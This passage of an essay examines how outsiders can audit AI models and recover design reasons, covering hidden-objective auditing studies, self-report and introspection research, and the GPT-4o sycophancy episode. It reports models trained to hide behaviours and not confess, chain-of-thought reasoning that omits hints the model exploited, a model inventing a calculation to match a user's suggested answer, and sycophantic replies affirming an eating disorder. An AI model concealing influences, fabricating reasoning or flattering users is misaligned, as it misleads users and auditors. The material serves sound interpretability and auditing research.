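He and colleagues avoid much of this trouble by claiming less. They copy the outputs of attention heads from one run to another unchanged, so no translation can produce the result. They also claim only that some small set of heads is enough, so finding a second such set wouldn't refute them. In five of their smaller language models they could check all 10,296 pairs of heads, and in each model exactly one pair passed.

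### Auditors with and without inside access

These experiments start from a specific claim about a mechanism. An auditor who suspects that something is wrong with a model usually has no such claim to test and must first find the problem. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an exercise in which teams with different access looked for a model's hidden objective. An exercise with only one model can't separate the value of access from the skill of the teams or the quirks of the model, so later studies have used many models and the same auditor throughout.

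In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. They trained some models on example conversations and others on documents that described the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

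| Auditor's access | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat plus many varied openings for the model's own reply | 51.6% |
| Chat plus an internal push towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without access to the model's internal states. Tools that read or changed those states helped with some models trained on documents, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made little difference with models trained on conversations. Pushing the model towards honesty by adding a pattern to its internal state made the auditor perform worse.

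This doesn't show that the internal states held less information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone, but the agent didn't use them enough, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a guess. A more skilful auditor might get more from the same tools. The outside tools also required more access than an ordinary customer has, since the auditor could write the beginning of the model's reply or remove the usual chat format.

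The task also favoured outside access. The auditor had to name a behaviour, and a behaviour shows up in the outputs once someone finds the right input, so a tool that tries many different inputs suits the task well. Such a tool could not tell the recurrent system from its feed-forward twin at the delay where their outputs agree.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) used models with planted biases in medical cases and gave an AI auditor three tools that work on a model's internals, in addition to ordinary questioning. Questioning alone worked better the more often a model stated its bias (a correlation of 0.79), so it was weakest on the models where internal tools would be most useful. Those tools helped only some of the time. All three improved the auditor's results on models with a racial bias, but steering the internal state lowered its score by 0.21 on models with an age bias.

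## Whether a system can report its own reasons

An outsider can ask a system why it gave an answer. The reply is a self-report, the system's own account of how or why it produced an output. Language models give such reports fluently, and if these reports were reliable, an auditor could skip most of the work of tracing circuits. But the same words can be connected to the output in quite different ways.

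Suppose three pupils each write 95 as the answer to 36 + 59, and each page also has the line "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9". Anna wrote the line first and read her answer off it, so the line is a cause of the answer. If someone had changed her carried 1 to a 0, she would have written 85. Ben did these steps in his head and wrote them down afterwards, so his line is a true description of the cause. Carla remembered the answer from yesterday's lesson and added the line afterwards because the teacher likes to see working, so her line justifies the answer but played no part in how she got it.

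The three pages look the same, so reading a line carefully tells the teacher only whether it is a good justification. To find out whether the line is a cause of the answer, she has to change it and see whether the answer changes. To find out whether it accurately describes how the pupil got the answer, she has to vary the pupil's method and see whether the line changes.

### How people explain their choices

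In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people's explanations of their own behaviour are often like Carla's, except that people believe them. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

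In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. The pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. The students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

People also credited things that had no effect. Students read a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby, and some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour using a general theory of causes,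 which an onlooker could apply just as well. Such explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often everyday explanations are mistaken. Their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes they said people can't report. The critics also reanalysed one of Nisbett's related studies, whose statistical tests they considered inappropriate, and found clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes.

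Another problem is that the results describe groups, not individual students. If 10% of students give the expected answer without the word pairs and 20% give it with them, about half of those who gave it after seeing the pairs would have given it anyway. A student who credited his mother may therefore have been right, but we can't tell from the experiment which students were.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection is meant to be about. One way to develop this is to imagine a shopper who says that the last pair felt softer. She may be correctly reporting what she noticed and her reason for choosing that pair. The pair's position may explain why it felt softer, but she had no better way of knowing that than the interviewer did. On this reading, she knows her reason but not what caused it, which is much less alarming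 than not knowing her reason.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons that couldn't be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

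People noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. A generous count that included those who claimed afterwards to have noticed put the figure at 26% at most. People were no more likely to notice a switch when the two faces were less alike. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face in their hand. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say that they liked dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Independent raters found the explanations for switched photographs as detailed, emotional and confident as those for unswitched ones. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would notice such a switch.

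*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports similar results with jam and tea. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit.

Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the switches and were too polite to mention them. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, the effect persists when researchers take social pressure and attention into account. Johansson and colleagues concede that most people would have spotted the switches immediately if their task had been to look for them. So the result applies to people who have no reason to be on guard, which is how people usually are when they explain themselves.

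The experiment shows that a person can produce a fluent and sincere justification without consulting any memory of the cause, and that listeners can't tell the difference. Someone asked why she chose the photograph she is holding may just describe what is attractive about it. The experiment doesn't show that people's explanations of choices they really made are false.

### A language model explains its arithmetic

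In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models, works out 36 + 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that a person can interpret, and followed the effects of some features on others. They found two paths that run in parallel:

1. One path handles rough size. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
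2. The other path handles the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate something like an entry in a memorised table, which leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. The model combines the two results. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word and, after it answered, asked how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also traced how the model computed the sum in this version of the question, and found the same two paths.

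The reply is partly right, because the model does get the 5 from the 6 and the 9. But the trace shows nothing that corresponds to carrying. This evidence comes from one sum in one small model, and the tracing method misses some of what happens inside. The researchers attribute this mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition by different routes. It learned to explain addition by imitating the many explanations people wrote in its training text, while its adding mechanism is whatever training happened to produce. Nisbett and Wilson similarly argue that people explain themselves with general knowledge that may not fit the case.

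Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a model that adds differently. For 6 + 8, it separately works out the sum's remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers, then combines them. A model that learned its explanations from people would probably describe carrying here too. If so, asking would not help an outsider tell the two mechanisms apart.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

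Claude's explanation came after its answer, so it can't have caused the answer. Many models now write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model takes in what it has already written as it produces each new word, so these steps can be a cause of the answer, like Anna's line. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task.

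The reasoning steps a model writes out may be the ones it took, or they may sometimes be a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached. Anthropic's researchers found cases of both in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the computation they traced. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly, and the user claimed to have worked out that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. When the researchers changed the user's number, the model's reasoning led to the new number.

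The 0.8 probably helped cause the final answer, since the model went on to multiply it by 5. But it was written as the result of a calculation when it came from the user's suggestion. A written step can therefore help cause the output even if it falsely describes how the model arrived at that step.

Researchers look for omissions like this on a larger scale by planting hints. They give a model a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C, and look at the cases where the hint changes the model's answer. Then they count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young reports the results of a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues and tests 12 more recent or openly available models on 498 questions with the same six types of hint:

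| Model | Tested by | Reasoning acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of the 12 | Young, 2026 | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of the 12 | Young, 2026 | 89.9% |

Training type and model family predicted acknowledgment rates better than model size did. The type of hint mattered too. In Young's tests, models acknowledged a user's suggestion 53.9% of the time. In another study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave with a new kind of influence. Most worryingly, Chen and colleagues found that when training led a model to exploit hints more often, it still mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

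Reasoning models usually write a separate answer for the user, and developers often hide the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the answer in 10,506 cases from the same 12 models. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning acknowledged the hint and the answer left it out. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model whose reasoning acknowledged hints most often in Young's test.

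Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. The counts don't quite establish this. The reasoning often runs to thousands of words or parts of words, so there are many more chances for a hint to be mentioned there than in a short answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also treats a model as influenced whenever it gives the wrong answer that the hint suggested, but the model might have made some of those mistakes without the hint. It is also hard to judge what counts as an acknowledgement, and when Young applied three methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Still, these problems seem unlikely to fully account for a rate as low as 25%, and a low rate is enough to show that a reader can't take silence about an influence as evidence that there was none.

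### States that researchers planted

The evidence is mixed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models could report an internal state that he had put into them. To find the activity pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's activity when it had to talk about dust and subtracted its average activity for other words. He told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its internal state, and asked whether it noticed anything.

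A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply that reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own output. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

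To check whether the injected patterns just made the model more inclined to answer "yes", Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no". He found no increase in "yes" answers. The pattern might also have made the model more likely to talk about dust, so that it claimed to notice something only as a way to bring dust up. Lindsey therefore invited the model to name any concept it liked if it noticed nothing, and it still detected 18% of 50 injections.

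This is good evidence that some self-reports are descriptions and not just justifications, because Lindsey changed the state and the report changed with it. But the model failed about 80% of the time. In one trial with "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey also warns that the model may have made up the details in its successful reports, such as how the thought felt. The model can also detect a state without identifying it. Strong random patterns led it to report an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, but the words it named had no apparent connection to one another. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) scores detection and identification separately, after telling the model that half of the trials contain an injection.

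Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, and in its next reply the model called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. Most of Johansson's participants accepted the wrong photograph without any sign of checking it against their earlier choice. The model did check its earlier activity, which is why altering that activity changed its answer.

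Even so, noticing "dust" is very different from explaining an answer. Nisbett and Wilson quote the psychologist George Miller's view that people are conscious of the results of thinking, not the process. Lindsey's experiments show at most that models have some access to results. A model could correctly report that it had "near 92" and "ends in 5" in mind while adding, and still be wrong about how they led to 95.

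Lindsey also cites earlier studies in which models showed some ability to predict their own behaviour. To show that this ability relies on information from inside the model, researchers have to compare the model with a second one trained on records of the first model's behaviour. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues reported that models predicted their own behaviour better than these second models did, though only on simple tasks. This suggests that the models used information that wasn't in the records. But they were predicting their output, which is part of their function. A model might do this by computing its answer internally, without any information about how it computes it.

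### Trust without opening heads

People can't inspect one another's brains, and they explain their own choices badly, but they trust each other enough to run companies together and stay married. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, argue in an article for Warwick Business School that this trust is possible because people test explanations instead of simply accepting them. They ask what someone would have done if the facts had been different, point out contradictions with earlier statements, and watch how the person responds to a challenge. Chater and Myers propose that people question AI systems in the same way, as a normal part of using them.

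On this view, a justification for a decision can be useful even if it doesn't describe what caused the decision. Suppose a loan officer says she refused an application because the applicant earned too little. She should then approve a similar application from someone who earns more. If she refuses that one too, her stated reason can't be the full explanation. If she applies it consistently, her customers can rely on it without knowing anything about her brain.

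For this to work with a machine, the questioner has to test what the machine does as well as what it says it would do. Claude could probably answer any number of follow-up questions about carrying consistently, because it has read so much about the school method. Its mistakes would be better evidence, as they were with the sealed adding machines. A model that combines a rough estimate with a last digit could answer 83 for 41 + 52 if its estimate were 87, because 83 is the closest number ending in 3. A forgotten carry couldn't explain that mistake, since the sum involves no carrying.

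Such tests are easier with machines in one respect, because a tester can restart a model from the same point as often as she likes and change one thing each time. A person who has seen a hint will still remember it when asked the same question without it. The hint experiments use these restarts to find influences that the model's reasoning leaves out.

Other differences make questioning a model less reliable than questioning a person. Chater and Myers point out that people share a biology and a kind of experience, which gives us some reason to think that another person's familiar explanation has a familiar cause. A language model learned its explanations from people but didn't inherit their mechanism, so a familiar explanation from a model is weak evidence of a familiar cause. A loan officer's record is also evidence of how she will decide next month, whereas a company can replace its model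 overnight. Training can also teach a model not to confess when questioned, as it had in the models that Sheshadri and colleagues audited. Chater and Myers accept that a system could pass all their checks and still be deceiving its users.

Even a model with perfect insight into its own mechanism couldn't learn by looking inside itself why its makers chose that mechanism. As Lindsey notes, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, because it learned to say so in training, not because it examined itself. If ChatGPT now gives the right explanation for its goblins, it presumably learned that explanation from something OpenAI published. An outsider who wants the design rationale does better to ask the makers, though an engineer explaining a choice she made two years ago may sincerely give the reason that now seems most plausible to her instead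 of the one she acted on.

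## From a mechanism to the reasons for its design

An engineer's reasons for a design are mostly about things outside the machine, such as the job the customer wanted done, the price of brass that year and the alternatives she rejected. An outsider who has a complete description of the mechanism but can't ask her has to work backwards to a problem it would solve, and quite different problems may have the same solution.

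### A chip with nothing hidden

The outsider also has to know what the parts do together, which a list of parts doesn't show. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested how well the standard methods of brain research could explain a system that engineers already understood. The system was the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. An earlier team had photographed the chip's silicon and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A simulation based on this map gave Jonas and Kording the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

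They also knew what a good explanation would look like, since most computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding numbers held in small stores called registers. The adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Jonas and Kording had the chip start up three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and disabled the transistors one at a time by jamming each in the "on" position. A game counted as lost if the chip never drew its first picture. Disabling a transistor stopped all three games in 1,560 cases, two games in 200 cases and a single game in 186. In another 1,565 cases it made no difference. (These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

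The 186 transistors only help with simple operations such as adding, which one game happened to need while starting up and the others did not, so calling one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. The chip was on sale before any of the three games came out, so nobody can have designed a part of it for Donkey Kong.

Other methods also gave misleading results. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of the five examples in the paper was directly involved in setting it. Different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but their frequencies were a side effect of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence which correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip collects its results, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the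 registers. A method that reduces all the activity to six patterns did detect the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Together, these results did not explain how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions.

The study is evidence against using these methods naively, but it doesn't show that a chip can't be understood from the inside. Jonas and Kording only watched the chip start up, because their simulator was too slow to play the games. They think damaging the chip would have been more informative if it had been running code that repeated one operation. Comparing several processors might also have helped, and knowing that processors contain adders would have let them search for adders. *A dynamical perspective* suggests that research on gene regulation in single cells is in a similar position, with a lot of data and few satisfying mechanisms.

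The suggestion about adders partly reverses the usual order of inference. Someone who knows to look for an adder already knows something about what people build processors to do, and uses that knowledge to find the mechanism.

### Reading a design as a good solution

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990) that people interpret all designed objects in roughly this way, by assuming that an object is good at something and then asking what that could be. His best example is the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. It might have been a clock, or the machinery for a moving statue. Dennett considers it almost certain that it was a model of the planets, because it would have been a good one. Its wheels turn at speeds that match what people then knew about the planets' motions.

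The same reasoning can rule out a purpose. Builders of medieval cathedrals used an extendable device called a cerce, which the architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc took to be a movable support for the stones of a vault. A later historian, John Fitchen, replied that as a support it would have been too weak when extended and would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have. He concluded that it was an adjustable template, and worked out a better way to hold up the stones.

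A good fit is stronger evidence of design when it is less likely to happen by accident. Dennett mentions that an obsolete mainframe computer makes a fine anchor for a large boat. So does almost anything heavy, so this is no evidence that anyone designed the computer as an anchor. The gears are much less likely to fit by accident. If a mechanism had five wheels, and each could have turned at any of 20 distinguishable speeds, the chance that all five would match the right planets by accident would be 1 in $20^5$, or 1 in 3.2 million.

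Dennett goes further, saying that the inventor is "just another user", whose plans don't settle what an object is for. If the boat's owner uses the computer as an anchor, it is an anchor. He may well be right about what an object is for now, but someone looking for the design rationale wants to know the inventor's plans. Dennett accepts that his method often can't recover this history. He imagines sending Martian biologists a hen, a Pekingese, a barn swallow and a cheetah, and asking which ones people had bred. The Martians might notice that the hen neglects her eggs and that the dog couldn't survive in the wild. But they might mistake the swallow for a pet, because it likes to nest in buildings.

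Some features are side effects of other features rather than solutions to a problem. In 1979, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned their colleagues about this, using the example of St Mark's in Venice, where mosaics fill the tapering triangular spaces between the arches under the dome. A dome on round arches always leaves such spaces, but the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect created the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin also complained that biologists could always invent a plausible story about what a feature was good for.

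Dennett replies that such stories have consequences that biologists can test. If a bird lays four eggs because four is the best number, facts about food and survival should imply that three or five would do worse. When a prediction fails, he wants biologists to look for a missed factor before concluding that the design is second-rate. This can lead to discoveries, but someone who always looks for a missed factor will never find out that a feature has no purpose.

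### Four holes in one machine

Suppose the back plate of the carrying machine has four round holes of the same size, and the maker later brings out a model with three columns.

| Hole | Why it is there | What happens in the three-column model |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum | It is directly above the carrying lever, which is the best place to add oil | There are two of them, because there are now two levers |
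| By-product | A peg held the plate there while the factory cut it | It stays, and it also appears in the factory's coffee grinders |
| Leftover | A cord for a bell came out there in an older model that had one | It disappears if someone draws the plate afresh |
| Compromise | It takes the screw that fixes the machine to a counter; a corner would be stronger, but a gear is in the way | It moves to the corner if the gear has moved |

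From outside, she sees only four holes. Opening the machine helps with the oil hole, since the lever is visible underneath. But the peg hole and the cord hole have nothing behind them, so she can't tell from the mechanism which is which. And if she hangs the machine on a nail by the peg hole and it hangs perfectly straight, she may wrongly conclude that the hole is for hanging it.

The answer can also change. If many customers hang up their machines this way, the maker might keep the hole for their sake after the factory stops using pegs. The hole would then have a new design rationale, although the hole itself would be the same.

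### What programmers write down

With software, an outsider may have the whole mechanism as readable text, along with documents in which the programmers explain it. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argues that the code and documents always leave out some of what the programmers know. In his view, the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, meaning the knowledge that lets them explain the program, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have this theory know how the program relates to the outside world, why each part is the way it is, and how best to change it.

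His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group A had written one that worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and group A gave them the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice. In several major cases, group B proposed patches that ignored the compiler's existing facilities, which the documents discussed at length, and would have ruined its simplicity. Group A spotted the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but many shapeless additions had made it useless.

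Naur concludes that rebuilding a program's theory from its documents alone is "strictly impossible". He then softens this, saying that an attempt would be costly at best and might produce a different theory from the original. The softer claim has better support, because he relies on two cases from his own experience or that of people he knew, and because group B's problem was how to extend the design well, which is harder than learning why group A had chosen it. Many design reasons are easy to write down and understand, such as "we stored the answers in a table because memory was cheap". Still, group B had the relevant explanations and failed to see what followed from them.

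Documents can also be deliberately misleading, for good reasons. In *A Rational Design Process*, the software engineers Parnas and Clements say that nobody has ever designed a system by deriving it logically from its requirements. They give several reasons, which also explain why programs contain leftovers and compromises. Customers don't know exactly what they want, and circumstances change halfway through. Programmers avoid throwing away finished work, reuse software from other projects because it is good enough, and sometimes take on a project just to try out a favourite idea.

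Parnas and Clements nevertheless recommend writing the documents that a rational process would have produced. If the program changes later, they say, its programmers should rewrite the documents as if the change had been part of the original design. They compare this to mathematics, where people publish a polished proof and not the tortuous route to it.

This is sensible advice for people who have to maintain a program, but it makes the documents a poor record of what happened. If a programmer borrowed a component to save a week's work, the documents might present it as the natural choice. The reader gets a justification of the design, which may not be the actual reason for it.

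Parnas and Clements make one important exception, which is to record every alternative the designers considered and why they rejected it. This record is probably the most valuable part of the documentation for someone who wants the design rationale, because a rejected alternative usually leaves no trace in the finished program. They are also more optimistic than Naur about what documents can do. They describe a requirements document for an aircraft's software that people still used to plan tests and changes years after the software went into service.

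### A behaviour nobody asked for

Trained models have by-products too, since training can cause a behaviour that no developer wanted. ChatGPT's goblins were a harmless example.

A more serious one came after OpenAI finished updating GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that one user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

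Outsiders could see the flattery and when it began, but several explanations fit what they saw. OpenAI might have wanted a model that people would enjoy talking to for longer. Someone might have added an instruction to be agreeable, or training might have gone wrong. The quick change to the system prompt didn't show which explanation was right, because an instruction can suppress behaviour that came from training.

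In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the much fuller one that came three days later.

That account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), contains details that nobody could have worked out from the model's replies. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

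A made-up example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 10 points and a flattering one 8, while two new signals each give the honest reply 4 and the flattering one 9. If the developers add one new signal at 20% of the total, the honest reply still scores higher, by 8.8 to 8.2. If they add both at 20% each, the flattering reply scores higher, by 8.4 to 7.6. Training would then push the model towards flattery, and neither new signal could be singled out as the cause.

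OpenAI added the thumbs signal because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It released the update because its general tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company acted on the positive results.

The flattery itself seems to have had no such reason, since OpenAI's published model specification explicitly discouraged it. Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* argues that if Anthropic had published its training targets for Claude Opus 3, people could have avoided a lot of argument about whether particular behaviours were intended.

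We should be a little careful with OpenAI's account. The company calls it an early assessment and says only that the changes "may have" played a part. It doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in presenting the flattery as an accident rather than a way to keep customers. On the other hand, it admitted that it had overruled its own testers, which a company would be unlikely to invent. Even if OpenAI didn't intend the flattery, it could have foreseen it, because its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and people often approve of replies that agree with them.

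### When outsiders can work out the reasons

An outsider can infer the reasons for a design fairly well if she knows what the makers were trying to do and what limited them, and can compare several versions. The carrying machine's limit of two columns, for example, might be due to a shop's low prices, the cost of a third column or a school syllabus. If she learns that the customer was a shop, she can rule out the syllabus. If she also learns that a third column would have added only 2% to the cost, expense becomes an unlikely reason. If she then finds that the maker sold a three-column version in the same year to a shop with more expensive goods, it would be unreasonable to doubt that the limit came from the customer's prices, even though she has never spoken to the maker.

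The comparison works because the two machines differ in little except the customer. She would learn much less from a three-column machine made twenty years later, since the price of brass, the factory and the maker's taste could all have changed.

People who used ChatGPT before and after the update could similarly connect the flattery to the update, but not to any one of the several changes it contained. OpenAI could test each change separately, but this wouldn't be enough if the flattery came from a combination of them. With three changes, testing every combination would mean training up to eight versions of the model. This would reveal which combinations cause flattery, but an outsider would still need OpenAI's specification, its internal records or a witness to find out whether anyone at the company had wanted it.

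## What builders know and cannot write down

Records and witnesses can supply only what somebody knew and put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, opened *The Tacit Dimension* with the remark that people can know more than they can tell. *Tacit knowledge* (2020) notes that he quickly admitted it isn't easy to say exactly what this means.

### Attending from the clues to the whole

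Polanyi's argument begins with perception. Someone who moves a finger towards her eye normally sees its size as constant. If she watches it through a pinhole in a sheet of paper, it seems to swell as it approaches, because the paper hides surroundings she had relied on without looking at them. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, describes this as attending from such clues to the finger. She could look directly at some of the clues, such as the objects at the edge of her view, but she can't experience others at all, such as the contraction of her eye muscles.

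Polanyi thinks skills work in the same way. Someone who uses a stick to feel her way in the dark at first notices jerks against her palm, but with practice she notices only the objects the stick touches. A pianist who shifts his attention to his fingers may become unable to play. Polanyi concludes that we can describe the things we attend to, but are uncertain or ignorant about the things we know only by relying on them. An expert who explains her skill has to attend to things she normally only relies on, and she may not be able to identify them.

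He also cites a 1949 experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables, but couldn't say which ones they were. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for several years and then accepted it.

This explains why people find some knowledge hard to state, but it doesn't show that nobody could ever state it. Polanyi's own example of cycling suggests the opposite. A cyclist who starts to tip over has to steer into a curve on that side, and the radius of the curve should be proportional to

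$$\frac{v^2}{a}$$

where $v$ is her speed and $a$ is the angle of the tilt. At 5 metres per second and a tilt of 5°, the radius works out at about 29 metres, and at half that speed it is about 7. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't help anyone to ride. But it is a perfectly good statement of something cyclists do, and an engineer could use it to build a bicycle that balances itself.

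### Unstated, hard to state, impossible to state

People use "tacit" for knowledge that nobody has stated, knowledge that is hard to state and knowledge that nobody could state. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The words in brackets matter to anyone who wants a company to explain its product. If the knowledge is only unstated, asking may be enough. If it is hard to state, the company may need months to produce a useful account. If nobody could state it, a disclosure law can't produce it.

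Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, described three kinds of tacit knowledge in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could state but hasn't, perhaps because it is secret or she doesn't realise that others lack it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain. A cyclist can't explain how she balances, but scientists could in principle work it out. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules for using a language, belongs to a society, and Collins can't see how anyone would set it out in full. According to Taber's (2013) review of the book, Collins regards individuals as parasites on knowledge located in society.

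Only the collective kind is supposed to be impossible to state, and it is also the most controversial. Stephen Turner had already objected to the idea that people share such hidden knowledge in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994). He argued that people who perform alike may each have formed different habits, so we can't infer from their performance that they have all acquired the same thing. An observer has the same problem with three adding machines that all show 85.

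Taber reports that Collins uses collective knowledge to explain how humans, unlike machines, can act in ways that depend on understanding the social context. Language models trained on text now do a good deal of this, which raises another difficulty. Collins could reply that the text came from people who already had the knowledge, and that nobody can write down what the models learned either. That seems fair, but he would be conceding that written records can apparently carry knowledge nobody has stated, if they contain enough examples.

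### A laser that nobody built from a paper

Collins began with a case where it was easy to tell whether knowledge had reached a laboratory, because its laser either worked or didn't. The TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric") is a gas laser that runs at ordinary air pressure, where an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc. Its inventors avoided this by sending the discharge across the gas in pulses too short for an arc to form. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the device in 1970, two years after first running it. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at the seven British laboratories he found building one in the summer of 1971, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

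Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or an exchange of staff. Two people described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one. Contact didn't guarantee success. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but couldn't get it to run and gave up.

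Part of the explanation is ordinary secrecy. The early articles served mainly to claim priority, and one scientist said to Collins that he always told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Others answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, which worked well because the visitors didn't know what to ask.

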